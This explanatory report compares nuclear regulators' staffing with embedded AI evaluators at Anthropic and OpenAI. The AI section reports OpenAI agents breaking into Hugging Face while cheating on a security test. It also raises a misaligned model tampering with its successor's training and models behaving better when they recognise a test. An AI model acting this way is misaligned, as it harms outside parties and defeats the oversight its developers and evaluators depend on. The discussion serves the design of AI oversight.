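The NRC had about 3,100 employees in early fiscal 2006, fewer than in 1985, although more reactors were running. Then it prepared for a second building boom. Companies announced new plants after the 2005 tax incentives, and by the end of 2006 the NRC expected at least 20 applications for 29 reactors, the first applications to build reactors since 1979.

The agency planned to have nearly 4,000 employees by 2010:

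(4,000 − 3,100) ÷ 29 = 31 more staff for each expected reactor

The match with the old average of 30 is a coincidence. The new staff were mostly for reviewing applications, a job that ends once a plant is running, and the agency also expected an application for a nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. But the calculation shows roughly how many people the NRC thought it needed before any new reactor opened.

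Hiring was difficult because the NRC also had to replace people who were leaving. About 16 per cent of employees could retire in 2006, and the agency expected that share to reach a third by 2010. It therefore needed to hire 300 to 400 people a year, and it hired 371 in fiscal 2006.

Reviewing a new plant was expected to take about 100,000 staff hours over 30 months, plus another year for public hearings, according to Workforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Aggressively Expands Headcount*. At 1,500 working hours a year, that is about 67 person-years. Twenty such reviews would have taken more than 1,300 person-years, or about 330 people working for four years, without counting supervisors and support staff. An increase of 900 people was therefore generous but not absurd, as long as the applications arrived and stayed active.

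The companies had filed 17 applications when *Workforce* reported on the hiring. Government Executive (2017) reported that most of the plans were never carried out because of cheap natural gas and the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan. Only two of the planned reactors, at Vogtle in Georgia, started operating.

GAO found that the NRC's workforce grew by about 27 per cent and its budget by about 59 per cent from fiscal 2005 to 2010. The extra staff remained after applications for new reactors dropped off. In 2014 the agency began Project Aim, an effort to reduce its size and workload. It set a goal of cutting staff from 3,674 to 3,552 by the end of 2016 and reached 3,481, according to RadWaste Monitor.

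Shrinking also caused problems. In October 2015 the NRC had about 150 people in posts it had no money for and about 120 vacant posts that were funded. These numbers were unreliable because managers had counted the posts inconsistently. The agency offered 105 staff a buyout or early retirement, and 49 accepted. It had too many project managers, supervisors and support staff, and too few cybersecurity specialists.

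GAO's *Strategic Human Capital Management* (2017) found that the NRC had cut 587 FTEs since its staffing peaked in 2011 without setting goals for its size or mix of skills beyond the two-year budget cycle. GAO warned that imprecise cuts could leave the agency with the wrong staff for its work. The Union of Concerned Scientists criticized Project Aim for ending research on fires and on how radioactive material spreads through water after a severe accident. The Fukushima accident had released such material into the Pacific a few years earlier.

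### The losses of 2024 to 2026

The NRC's headcount fell 16 per cent, from 2,957 in July 2024 to 2,477 in June 2026. About 740 people left and about 270 joined, according to Freedom Bunker's *The NRC Lost A Sixth Of Its Staff* (2026), an opinion article that reports GAO's detailed figures. The net loss was about 240 people a year, more than twice the rate after staffing peaked in 2011.

Nine in ten departures were retirements or resignations, and the NRC dismissed only four people. Most people left voluntarily, but that doesn't explain why so many left at the same time. In 2016, 60 per cent of the agency's staff would be able to retire within five years, but the agency judged a wave of departures highly unlikely because people usually stayed on. Attrition was then about 5 or 6 per cent a year. It reached 7.6 per cent in fiscal 2024 and 12.4 per cent in fiscal 2025.

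The NRC and most of the outside experts and groups that GAO interviewed cited higher attrition and competition from the industry. The timing suggests that politics also mattered. In 2025 the agency went through a federal hiring freeze, an executive order demanding thorough reform, and the start of a reorganisation. These events don't prove why any particular person left, but they gave engineers who could already draw a pension more reason than usual to leave.

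The hiring freeze made it harder to replace staff who left. Commissioner Crowell told senators in May 2026 that the NRC had lost 510 people in 16 months and hired 59, according to FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism*. Most of the 270 recruits GAO counted over two years therefore probably joined before the freeze. By the spring of 2026, new hires again outnumbered departures, according to Freedom Bunker.

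Congress tried to make hiring easier with the ADVANCE Act of July 2024, which let the NRC hire some people directly, pay them more and award bonuses. GAO found that over the next two years the agency gave $335,000 in performance bonuses to 18 people but didn't use its new powers over hiring and pay. The NRC had told Congress in 2025 that it had hired 27 people directly since October 2024, presumably under older powers. Officials said that before using the new powers they needed to finish the reorganisation and a new workforce planning tool, which they had delayed several times and now expect by the end of December 2026.

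### Whether the NRC can still do its work

The main evidence for optimism comes from licensing. In late September 2026 the NRC approved construction of the Clinch River reactor after a 14-month review, four months ahead of schedule. It had earlier estimated that the same kind of licence would take 36 months. Most of the NRC officials and others GAO interviewed weren't worried about safety or delays, and officials said that with more efficient methods the agency could need about 300 fewer full-time posts.

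Those 300 posts would cover a little over 60 per cent of the net loss, leaving about 180 departures uncovered even if the agency's forecast is right. In the 2027 budget, Chairman Ho Nieh attributed savings of about 70 FTEs in licensing and oversight to the ADVANCE Act, according to EIN Presswire's *Chairman Capito Asks NRC Commissioners About ADVANCE Act Implementation and Increased Efficiency*, so the NRC would have to find most of the 300 elsewhere.

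At the same hearing, Crowell argued that the NRC could meet its fast schedules because it was handling roughly one major application at a time, and that handling several at once, for different technologies, would be much harder. Commissioner Douglas Weaver replied that the agency was changing how it licenses reactors, not asking fewer people to do the old work faster.

Both could be right. The Clinch River review is good evidence that the NRC can review one small reactor quickly when it makes that project a priority, but weaker evidence about the rest of its work. The backlog of licence amendments grew during the review, and a regulator can keep its most visible project moving by delaying routine work.

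GAO considers it too soon to tell whether the new methods have made up for the lost staff. *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026) listed having enough knowledgeable people for licence reviews among the matters needing the NRC's prompt attention. The NRC hadn't carried out any of the nine priority recommendations GAO had identified a year earlier.

Safety is harder to judge than speed. The NRC cut inspections in July 2026 while its staff was shrinking, weakening one of the main ways of noticing a decline in safety. Allison Macfarlane, a former chair of the NRC, told Nilsen that political influence over the regulator could put the whole country at risk. She cited Fukushima, where the company's own inspections had overlooked safety problems. An NRC employee said inspectors still find significant problems that the plants have missed. Neither comment shows that American plants have become less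 safe.

### The charge that the NRC slowed nuclear power

Critics have long argued that the NRC itself kept the nuclear industry from growing. The May 2025 executive order, quoted in FedScoop's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission has IT recs to address*, claimed that the agency had "failed to license new reactors" while technology improved.

The history after Three Mile Island partly supports this charge. Companies had to change half-built plants to meet stricter standards, and a few of the projects went broke, according to The Nation's *After Three Mile Island*. Companies cancelled plans for about 100 other plants because of the cost. At one project in Washington state, workers had to reinstall a section of pipe 17 times. Changing a rule during construction is especially expensive because the owner pays for the delay as well as the new work.

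The NRC took nearly four years to license the two new reactors at Vogtle when it had close to 4,000 staff, but approved Clinch River in 14 months with about 2,500. Freedom Bunker concludes that staff size never held up licensing.

That comparison is too favourable to the smaller NRC. The Vogtle licence allowed the company to build and operate two large reactors, while the Clinch River permit only covers building one small reactor. Fermi America's application is a closer match because it seeks the same kind of licence for the same design as Vogtle. It is projected to take 62,000 staff hours, compared with the 100,000 that the NRC expected for a new plant in the 2000s. That is still a large reduction, though some of it comes from reusing an approved design.

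The main reply to the historical charge is that the industry's troubles began before the accident. American companies eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered from 1974 to 1978. Electricity demand was growing more slowly than they had expected, and high interest rates made long projects expensive. Poor management also contributed, and in 1985 *Forbes* called the industry "the largest managerial disaster in history". Cheap gas similarly hurt plans made in the 2000s to build reactors.

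Some critics have instead argued that the NRC was too lenient. In the 1990s, POGO found that the agency had yet to verify 389 high-priority safety improvements that companies claimed to have made. Another 76, at 62 or more plants, were unfinished. The NRC had considered some of these problems "resolved" as early as 1978. Both criticisms can be true, because an agency can impose expensive requirements and still fail to check whether companies have met them.

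The cost of the NRC's staff is too small to have stopped many reactors. For a reactor of 1,000 megawatts that runs 90 per cent of the time, the average payment of $7.3 million a year comes to:

$7.3 million ÷ 7.9 million megawatt-hours = $0.92 for each megawatt-hour

Wholesale electricity usually sells for tens of dollars per megawatt-hour. If the NRC made nuclear power uneconomic, the main causes were delays and requirements, which don't depend in any simple way on how many people it employs. A larger staff can ask more questions but also finish more reviews. The criticism is therefore stronger against the NRC's rules and procedures than against its size.

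### Whether any year gives the right ratio

The high ratios are the easiest to rule out as benchmarks for a stable industry, because they would overstate the staff it needs. The 44 staff per reactor in 1982 included people working on dozens of unfinished plants, and the 38 in 2010 included people hired for plants that were never built. Both ratios may still be realistic for a regulator whose industry is growing.

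The NRC's 2026 ratio of 26 staff per reactor may be too low to serve as a benchmark. It resulted from unplanned departures, and the new inspection and licensing methods that might make it sufficient are only months old.

Early 2006 is the best candidate for a benchmark because few reactors were under construction and the NRC had barely begun hiring for new ones. The ratio was then 30 staff per reactor. But the agency had gaps in important skills, and four years earlier it had missed the corrosion at Davis-Besse while its regional office had vacancies. Its staff also had extra security work after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

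The safety record gives no basis for choosing a better benchmark year. It improved over the 25 years to 2025, while the number of staff per reactor rose to 38 and then fell back to 30. That counts against a strong, immediate effect of staff numbers on safety, but a weaker effect, or one that takes a decade to appear, would be almost impossible to see in these figures.

The 2006 ratio and the corrected 1982 ratio are both close to 30 staff per reactor, so 30 fairly describes how the NRC has staffed a mature industry. But the two ratios are not independent estimates of how many staff the work requires, because the agency mostly based each year's budget on the previous year's.

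## What regulators with few reactors need

Slovenia and the Netherlands have one nuclear power reactor each. Slovenia's regulator employs 46 people and the Dutch regulator has 177 full-time equivalents. The American ratio of 18.4 staff per reactor would give each of them about 18. A government overseeing a handful of AI developers would be more like these regulators than like the NRC. It would need lawyers, rule-writers and specialists before it examined its first company, and it would have few companies to spread them over.

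### Two regulators with one reactor each

The Slovenian Nuclear Safety Administration had 46 employees at the end of 2024, according to Slovenia's national report under the Convention on Nuclear Safety. This headcount includes an intern and several people on fixed-term contracts. The staffing plan allowed only 44 full-time employees, and the agency was using short-term contracts to cope with a shortage.

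Besides the Krško power plant, the agency oversees industrial radiation sources, radiation monitoring and the control of nuclear materials. A separate body under the health ministry oversees radiation in medicine, and an agency of the defence ministry does much of the emergency planning.

The Dutch regulator, the Authority for Nuclear Safety and Radiation Protection (ANVS), has a much wider job. The Netherlands' report under the Convention puts ANVS's staff at 176.8 FTEs at the end of 2024, including two board members. They oversee the Borssele power plant as well as research reactors, transport, waste and nearly every other use of radiation in the country. ANVS (2026) describes work on a strategy for overseeing nuclear medicine, a growing field.

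ANVS is also preparing for the new nuclear power plants, up to four, that the Dutch government wants. ANVS's *Expertise more important than ever* (2025) explains that the agency is taking on more staff as the Netherlands becomes a "medium-sized nuclear country". The figure of 177 therefore overstates the staff needed to oversee one running reactor. However, the responsible ministry took over the drafting of policy and legislation in 2020, so ANVS needs fewer people for that work than some other regulators do.

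Neither total includes outside experts. ANVS keeps the core disciplines in-house and buys in the rest, mostly from research institutes and companies known as technical support organisations. In 2024 it had €13.4 million for this out of a budget of €37.5 million. If a contractor's employee costs as much as one of its own, the money pays for more than half as many people again:

(€37.5 million − €13.4 million) ÷ 176.8 = about €136,000 for each FTE

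€13.4 million ÷ €136,000 = about 98 FTEs

The real number is probably lower, because consultants tend to charge more than a civil servant costs. In Slovenia, some of the outside help doesn't appear in the regulator's budget, because the plant's operator pays for the expert opinion it has to obtain from an authorised organisation before making certain changes.

France has merged its regulator with its main technical support organisation, so its staff total includes the kind of experts that the Slovenian and Dutch totals leave out. Comparing the three totals without correcting for this would make French regulation look more labour-intensive than it is.

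### Putting the figures on a like basis

The closest American equivalent is the 1,747 FTEs that the NRC budgeted in 2026 for operating reactors, including their share of corporate support. Comparing the small regulators with this figure means excluding their staff who work on other things, which requires some guesswork.

The Slovenian agency has five divisions, one of them for radiation safety and security. If the divisions are the same size, leaving that one out leaves 37 people. For the Netherlands, suppose that half the staff work on the power reactor or support people who do. The true share could easily be a third or two thirds.

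| Regulator | Power reactors | Published staff | Rough staff for power reactors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slovenia | 1 | 46 | 37 |
| Netherlands | 1 | 177 | 88 |
| United States | 95 | 2,802 | 1,747 |

(The American figures are budgeted FTEs. None of the figures includes contractors.)

Even after this correction, the Dutch regulator is more than twice the size of the Slovenian one, although each country has one reactor. Some of the difference may come from the guess of one half, and some from the Dutch preparations for new plants. But Slovenia is also a smaller country, and its regulator wants to hire more people, so its staff of 37 may be smaller than it needs because it can't get more.

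### A model with fixed and marginal staff

A simple way to describe these figures is to divide a regulator's staff into two parts:

S = F + m × n

S is the total staff and n is the number of reactors. F is the fixed staff, the people the regulator needs no matter how few reactors it oversees, and m is the marginal staff, the people it adds for each additional reactor. If F were zero, staff would rise in proportion to reactors and the American ratio would work for any country.

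Two regulators are enough to solve for both unknowns. With Slovenia and the United States:

m = (1,747 − 37) ÷ (95 − 1) = 18.2

F = 37 − 18.2 = 19

With the Netherlands and the United States:

m = (1,747 − 88) ÷ (95 − 1) = 17.6

F = 88 − 17.6 = 70

Counting all 177 Dutch staff lowers the marginal staff per reactor, m, to 16.7 and raises the fixed staff, F, to 160. The change in m is small because the NRC is so much larger than the other two regulators. F changes much more because it depends almost entirely on which small country is chosen and how much of its regulator's work counts as reactor work.

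A serious weakness of this method is that it assumes the NRC has the same fixed staff as Slovenia's regulator, and so attributes everything else the NRC does to the number of reactors. Much of that work, such as maintaining accident codes, would not increase with a 96th reactor.

The NRC's own budget gives a better estimate of m. In the 2027 request, 280 FTEs inspect power reactors and assess their performance, and 185 do the kinds of licensing that depend most directly on the number of reactors:

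(280 + 185) ÷ 95 = 4.9 for each reactor

This leaves out support staff. With its share of overhead, the operating-reactor programme has 1,622 FTEs, of whom 945 do technical work. If support grows in the same proportion:

4.9 × 1,622 ÷ 945 = 8.4 for each reactor

So m is probably between 5 and 8 for one more reactor of a familiar type. It could be somewhat higher, because the calculation treats the rest of the NRC's oversight work, such as enforcement, as fixed. A reactor of an unfamiliar design would also need more staff. Finland has five reactors at two plants, according to *Nuclear Energy in Finland* (2025). They are of three designs, so Finnish specialists can reuse less of their work than the number of reactors suggests.

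Planned plants need staff too. ANVS expects to grow to about 250 FTEs by 2030:

(250 − 177) ÷ 4 = about 18 for each planned plant

This is close to the cross-country estimate of m, but most of it is preparation for licensing and construction, as the NRC's hiring in the 2000s was. Some of it will also go to a new research reactor, so the true figure per power plant is lower.

Using 8 for m gives fixed staff of 29 in Slovenia and 80 in the Netherlands, and using 5 raises each by three. A reasonable range for F is therefore about 30 to 80. Across the different methods, the extremes are about 20 and 170 for F, and 5 and 18 for m. Data from more countries of similar scope would narrow the range for F. Data from regulators with ten or twenty reactors, such as those in Britain and Canada, could also test whether m stays constant as a fleet grows, which a line drawn between one reactor and 95 can't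 show.

### What the fixed staff do

Much of F consists of specialists. A reactor combines many kinds of engineering, and a regulator needs someone who understands each of them even if it oversees only one reactor. The Dutch national report lists about 14 areas of expertise at ANVS, including electrical engineering, fire safety, accident analysis, human factors, transport and law. Having two people in each area, so that work can continue when one is ill or resigns, would take about 28 people. The closeness to the Slovenian estimate of 29 is partly luck, but the calculation shows how a regulator can reach that size before counting any staff for inspections.

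Switzerland has four power reactors, and its regulator, ENSI, is organised in much the same way. ENSI's *Organigramm* (2026) shows separate sections for civil engineering, electrical engineering, accident analysis, human factors, security and geology, as well as for law, finance, personnel, information technology and communication. A fifth reactor would give most of these sections more work, but ENSI wouldn't need to add a new one.

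A periodic safety review shows why a regulator needs so many specialists for a single plant. Slovenian law requires one every ten years. The latest review of Krško covered 18 subjects, including ageing, radioactive waste and security, and identified 253 issues. The plant's operator did most of the work, but the regulator had to judge the results and approve a plan for dealing with the issues. This work took the regulator from February 2022, when the operator submitted its reports, until December 2023.

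Writing rules also requires broad expertise, although it takes less time than one might expect. Finland's regulator, STUK, has 45 guides on nuclear safety, which contained about 6,400 requirements after a thorough revision in 2013. In a smaller update in 2017 and 2018, STUK considered 5,000 comments and proposed changes and accepted 60 per cent of them. The work took about ten person-years, or five FTEs a year (STUK, 2022).

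The NRC budgeted 30 full-time equivalents (FTEs) for rules on operating reactors in 2026. Finland used a sixth as many to update its guides, for about a twentieth as many reactors. The comparison is rough because updating the guides takes more work than an ordinary year's rule-writing, and the Finnish guides also cover nuclear waste. More than 100 people at STUK, the Finnish regulator, took part in each of the update's two years, most of them presumably for a few weeks. Five full-time rule-writers could not have done the same job without those colleagues.

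Part of the work of applying new rules to existing plants, however, would grow with the number of plants. After the 2013 revision, STUK compared each existing facility with the new requirements one by one and decided where to allow exceptions. For example, it exempted the operating plants from the rules on protection against large aircraft crashes. More than 60 people spent six person-years on these decisions.

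Emergency response is fixed in a more literal way. To keep one desk staffed day and night, a regulator needs about six people, assuming 1,500 working hours a year each:

8,760 ÷ 1,500 = 5.8

Keeping someone at the desk takes the same number of staff whether that person is watching one reactor or fifty. A small regulator can avoid most of these posts by calling in staff who normally do other work. ENSI-Rat (2026), the board that supervises ENSI, reported that ENSI held two unannounced drills in 2025 to check that its emergency team could be ready within the required time. This arrangement is cheaper, but it still requires enough trained people to call.

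Small regulators also have to answer to parliaments, courts and the public. The Dutch regulator uses seven FTEs for communication alone, almost as many as the higher estimate of m.

Some of a small regulator's work doesn't fit neatly into F or m. Switzerland's Mühleberg reactor shut down for good in December 2019 and no longer counts as a running reactor, but dismantling it will take until 2031, and ENSI has to inspect the work and check the workers' radiation doses. ENSI is also reviewing plans for an underground waste repository, and would need geologists for that work even if every Swiss reactor closed.

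### How far the American ratio misleads

When F is the same everywhere, a ratio taken from a large fleet always gives a small fleet too few staff. A fleet of N reactors has a ratio of F ÷ N + m. Multiplying this by a smaller number of reactors, n, includes only a fraction n ÷ N of the fixed staff, so the result falls short by:

F × (1 − n ÷ N)

Based on the line through the Netherlands and the United States, a regulator with five reactors needs 70 fixed staff plus 17.6 people per reactor, or 70 + 5 × 17.6 = 158 people. Multiplying the American staff-per-reactor ratio by five gives only 92, because that ratio spreads the fixed staff over 95 reactors, so the result for five reactors leaves out 95 per cent of the fixed staff.

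But if m is only about 8, the NRC's own fixed staff must be far larger than the Slovenian or Dutch ones:

1,622 − 95 × 8 = 862

With an m of 5, the figure is 1,147. The NRC would apparently still have that many staff if it kept doing all its present work for hardly any reactors. No country with one reactor employs anything like that number, and the NRC would surely cut research and support if most of its plants closed. The figure is best read as the staff needed by a regulator that does nearly everything itself.

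How much staff a small fleet needs therefore depends mainly on which F applies. The table uses an m of 8 throughout:

| Reactors | At 18.4 for each reactor | With Slovenian fixed staff (29) | With Dutch fixed staff (80) | With American fixed staff (about 860) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 37 | 88 | 868 |
| 5 | 92 | 69 | 120 | 900 |
| 10 | 184 | 109 | 160 | 940 |
| 20 | 368 | 189 | 240 | 1,020 |

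For one reactor, the American ratio gives half the staff of Slovenia's regulator and just over a fifth of the staff of the Dutch one. It gives more staff than the Slovenian line at five reactors, and more than the Dutch line at ten. The ratio overtakes both because it includes, for every reactor, a share of the NRC's large research and support programmes, which small countries don't have. But a regulator with five reactors that wanted to be as self-sufficient as the NRC would need about ten times the staff the ratio gives.

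### What small regulators borrow

Small nuclear regulators can manage with few staff partly because they rely on large ones. Slovenia's reactor is an American design, and many of its regulator's staff have taken courses at the NRC's training centre in Tennessee. In 2024 Slovenia's regulator spent €432,000 on NRC programmes and on membership of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA, the United Nations body for nuclear energy) and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency. That was 14 per cent of its budget and would have paid for about ten more employees at Slovenian salaries, but ten employees couldn't have produced the standards, test data and experience it gets in return.

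Finland's regulator, STUK, bases its requirements largely on IAEA standards. When it rewrote its guides, it decided to include all the safety levels agreed by the Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association. STUK would have accomplished much less with ten person-years of work if it had written the rules from scratch.

The Netherlands uses foreign experts as well. ASNR's *Strengthening collaboration with the Dutch Nuclear Safety Authority ANVS* (2025) describes the French regulator's work in a consortium, led by the Belgian organisation Bel V, that supports ANVS under a contract awarded in 2022. Some of the experts who assess Dutch nuclear safety therefore work for the French regulator. The IAEA also sends teams to review regulators. Nuclear Engineering International reported that 16 experts from 13 countries took part in a review of the Dutch system, and that the review advised the government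 to provide enough resources for regulating future facilities.

The Slovenian and Dutch figures therefore underestimate F for a regulator that has nobody to borrow from. Counting the outside help that both regulators pay for corrects some of this. If half of ANVS's 98 bought-in FTEs work on the power reactor, Dutch fixed staff rise from 80 to about 130. Adding the people Slovenia could have hired with its membership fees and its budget for outside work on nuclear safety raises its figure from 29 to about 42. Both corrections are too small, because they count what the regulators pay for this help and not what they would have to spend without it.

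Borrowing has limits, so the underestimate is less severe than it might seem. A regulator that borrows a foreign standard has to employ people who understand it well enough to apply it, and its staff total already includes them. When STUK and the French and Czech authorities jointly assessed a French design for a small reactor, each started from its own country's laws, and they didn't try to agree on common requirements. Large countries also learn from small ones. ASNR's *Nuclear Safety Is a ‘Common Good’ for European Citizens* notes that Finland has unrivalled experience of overseeing a spent fuel repository, while France has unique experience with fusion facilities.

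Small regulators also do not borrow everything they could. ENSI had 51 research projects under way in 2025, although Switzerland could have relied on American and French results. Its supervisory board considers independent research essential to the agency's expertise and credibility, and objected when the federal government cut its contribution by almost 10 per cent.

A regulator with no foreign counterpart to learn from would probably need a fixed staff between the corrected Dutch figure of 130 and the American figure of 860. The number would be near the lower end if the regulator could still buy much of its expertise from outside, and near the upper end if it copied nearly everything the NRC does.

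In a new industry, most of the relevant experts might work for the companies. Relying on them would keep F low, but the ENSI-Rat reports that international reviewers regularly criticize leaving essential safety research to the nuclear industry. A regulator that heeded this criticism would have to hire or train its own experts, and would need most of them even if it oversaw only three companies.

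## Evaluators placed inside AI developers

The closest equivalent in AI to a resident inspector is a team of six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, who have worked inside Anthropic since October 2026. OpenAI signed narrower agreements with METR and three other groups in November. These embedded evaluators can see much more than outside testers normally do, but their access depends on the companies' permission. Covering one developer thoroughly would probably take about ten technical staff, so a team of six is a reasonable start but will leave a lot of material unread.

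### A proposal and a matching pledge

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators continuing access, much like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei compared them to bank supervisors, who sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its competitors, and Amodei called on governments to require the same of other developers.

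The evaluators would have desks, badges, company laptops and permissions like those of the internal risk-assessment teams, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). They could publish without Anthropic's editorial control. The company could remove sensitive information, but not a finding that merely made it look bad. Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models, but Amodei admits that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", as quoted in Ball's *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (2026).

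In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, broke into the company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a security test. This incident was one reason for the proposal. OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman said OpenAI would also adopt evaluators with employee-like access, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

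### Six people at Anthropic

METR's team has office space, company hardware and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. The team can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment (getting models to do what people intend), according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, citing TechCrunch.

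Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly question. The terms were much weaker for an earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have blocked or cut their review. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers kept their conclusions.

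METR doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, according to its *Featured Research*, although developers give it free access to their models. Its donors presumably pay the six salaries.

Anthropic has other evaluators on different terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs permission to publish. The consulting firm Accenture was the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named, and Anthropic pays it directly. Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

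Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets a standard that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. Accenture is probably too large to depend on Anthropic, but it still has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with it.

### Shorter projects at OpenAI

OpenAI's four agreements date from 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that Apollo Research will have six people inside the company for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developer. Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's own alignment tests and may return for about eight weeks in early 2027. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training, mainly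 for OpenAI's researchers.

The evaluators' access can include source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. They can also talk to researchers, but only to some of them, and they can't read the company's internal messages on Slack. In many cases OpenAI approves each member of the team, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.)

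Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential material, but it may not request them solely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish important information from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. Transluce can't publish its results for models that OpenAI uses only internally.

These terms fall well short of Altman's pledge. As thezvi notes, none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which was the first job on Amodei's list. OpenAI describes the projects as a first phase, so access could still improve.

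Fear may also keep employees from talking to evaluators. In October OpenAI fired three people, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). One said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whoever is right about the dismissals, an evaluator at OpenAI will probably hear less as a result.

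### How they differ from resident inspectors

METR's arrangement at Anthropic is the closest match to a resident inspector's, but the two differ in most of the features that make a resident hard to ignore:

| Feature | NRC resident inspector | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Right of entry | Federal regulation | Anthropic's voluntary commitment |
| Employer | The NRC | METR |
| Source of pay | Compulsory fees on the industry | METR's own funds |
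| Length of posting | Traditionally up to seven years | Ongoing, while Anthropic allows it |
| Programme of checks | Fixed procedures with minimum samples | No common minimum for developers |
| Power to escalate | The NRC can inspect further, impose sanctions or order a shutdown | Publication |
| Public reports | The NRC publishes its findings | METR publishes, subject to limited redactions |

The most important difference is probably in escalation. A resident inspector can't fine a company or close a plant alone, but the plant's managers know that the NRC can. METR can publish a critical report, but that might embarrass Anthropic without changing anything. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends clear escalation mechanisms and detailed public reports at least every quarter.

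METR has an advantage over a resident inspector because it can choose its own questions. Even at OpenAI, where its project is narrow, it can set priorities within the agreed training run. A fixed list of checks would make developers easier to compare, but it could quickly become outdated in such a young field.

Laws, or contracts where there is no law, determine whether evaluators can enter, escalate concerns and publish. Increasing METR's staff at Anthropic from six to 12 would not let them see the models' architecture or prevent Anthropic from ending the arrangement. The number of evaluators determines how many transcripts they can read, how many training runs they can follow at once and whether they can rotate before anyone grows too close to the company. A fixed programme of checks needs an authority that can set the minimum and enough people to do the checks.

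Amodei now wants legislation, outlined in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), that would include embedded evaluators, risk assessments, testing and audits, along with limits on how fast AI may improve itself.

### Annual audits and the White House accord

Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits of frontier developers from 2028. Anthropic supported the bill, according to The Decoder. A yearly audit is more like a visit from one of the NRC's specialist teams than the work of a resident inspector. If a company released eight models a year, auditors who came once would find most of them already in use. But a company can withdraw a voluntary invitation more easily than it can drop an audit required by law.

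California's AB 1405 provides for a state registry of AI auditors. A registry could make it easier to tell which auditors are qualified, which the NRC does for its own inspectors through training and examinations. A registered auditor would still need a contract or another law to gain access to a developer.

Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported that they pledged to monitor what their systems can do and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on assessing their safety practices. The accord covers more companies than the pledges by Amodei and Altman but commits each to less, because the auditor doesn't have to be embedded and the company chooses it. OpenAI says its four agreements support its commitments under the accord.

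None of these arrangements gives evaluators the kind of backing the NRC gives its resident inspectors. An earlier proposal by Amodei comes closer. According to The Decoder, he called for mandatory testing by qualified outsiders and a government agency that could block or withdraw a dangerous model, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an unsafe aircraft.

### Why continuous presence may suit AI

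Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing comes too late. A company may use a model internally long before the public can, and a misaligned model could do harm there, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. The danger also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which a test of the model doesn't examine. And a model that recognizes a test may behave better during it.

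Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it wrote this, so it had an interest in the conclusion. But the Hugging Face incident is good evidence for the argument. The agents broke in during OpenAI's internal testing, so even a perfect examination of the finished model would have come too late to prevent the damage.

The comparison with reactors also supports keeping evaluators at AI developers continuously. The NRC keeps resident inspectors at every plant because the condition of the equipment changes from day to day, even though a reactor's design hardly changes for decades. A model in training changes much faster than that equipment does.

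A resident inspector at a nuclear plant has to be there to see a leak, but most of the evidence about an AI model is in digital records that an auditor could read months later. If a company kept complete records, a yearly audit might find many of the same problems as an on-site evaluator. The case for continuous presence therefore depends on how much harm a model could do before the next audit and whether the company would record everything that mattered.

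AI evaluation is still unreliable, even when evaluators work inside the developer. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that test results are weak evidence of how a model behaves in other settings. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, called the evaluation of systems with several agents "a mess". Embedded evaluators can at least compare test results with how the model behaves when employees use it for real work.

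### How many people one developer would need

There is no standard number of evaluators per developer, so an estimate has to start from the amount of work they would do. This estimate assumes a company that does three major training runs and releases eight models a year, with each evaluator working 1,500 hours a year, the same as for NRC inspectors. The numbers of runs and releases are guesses and would differ between companies.

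**Every day.** Two evaluators are on duty each working day. They go through alerts from the systems that monitor the company's own agents, read a sample of what the agents did, and check which unreleased models are running and what they have permission to do. They also read new incident reports and attend planning meetings, partly to learn which training runs are coming up:

2 people × 8 hours × 250 days = 4,000 hours a year

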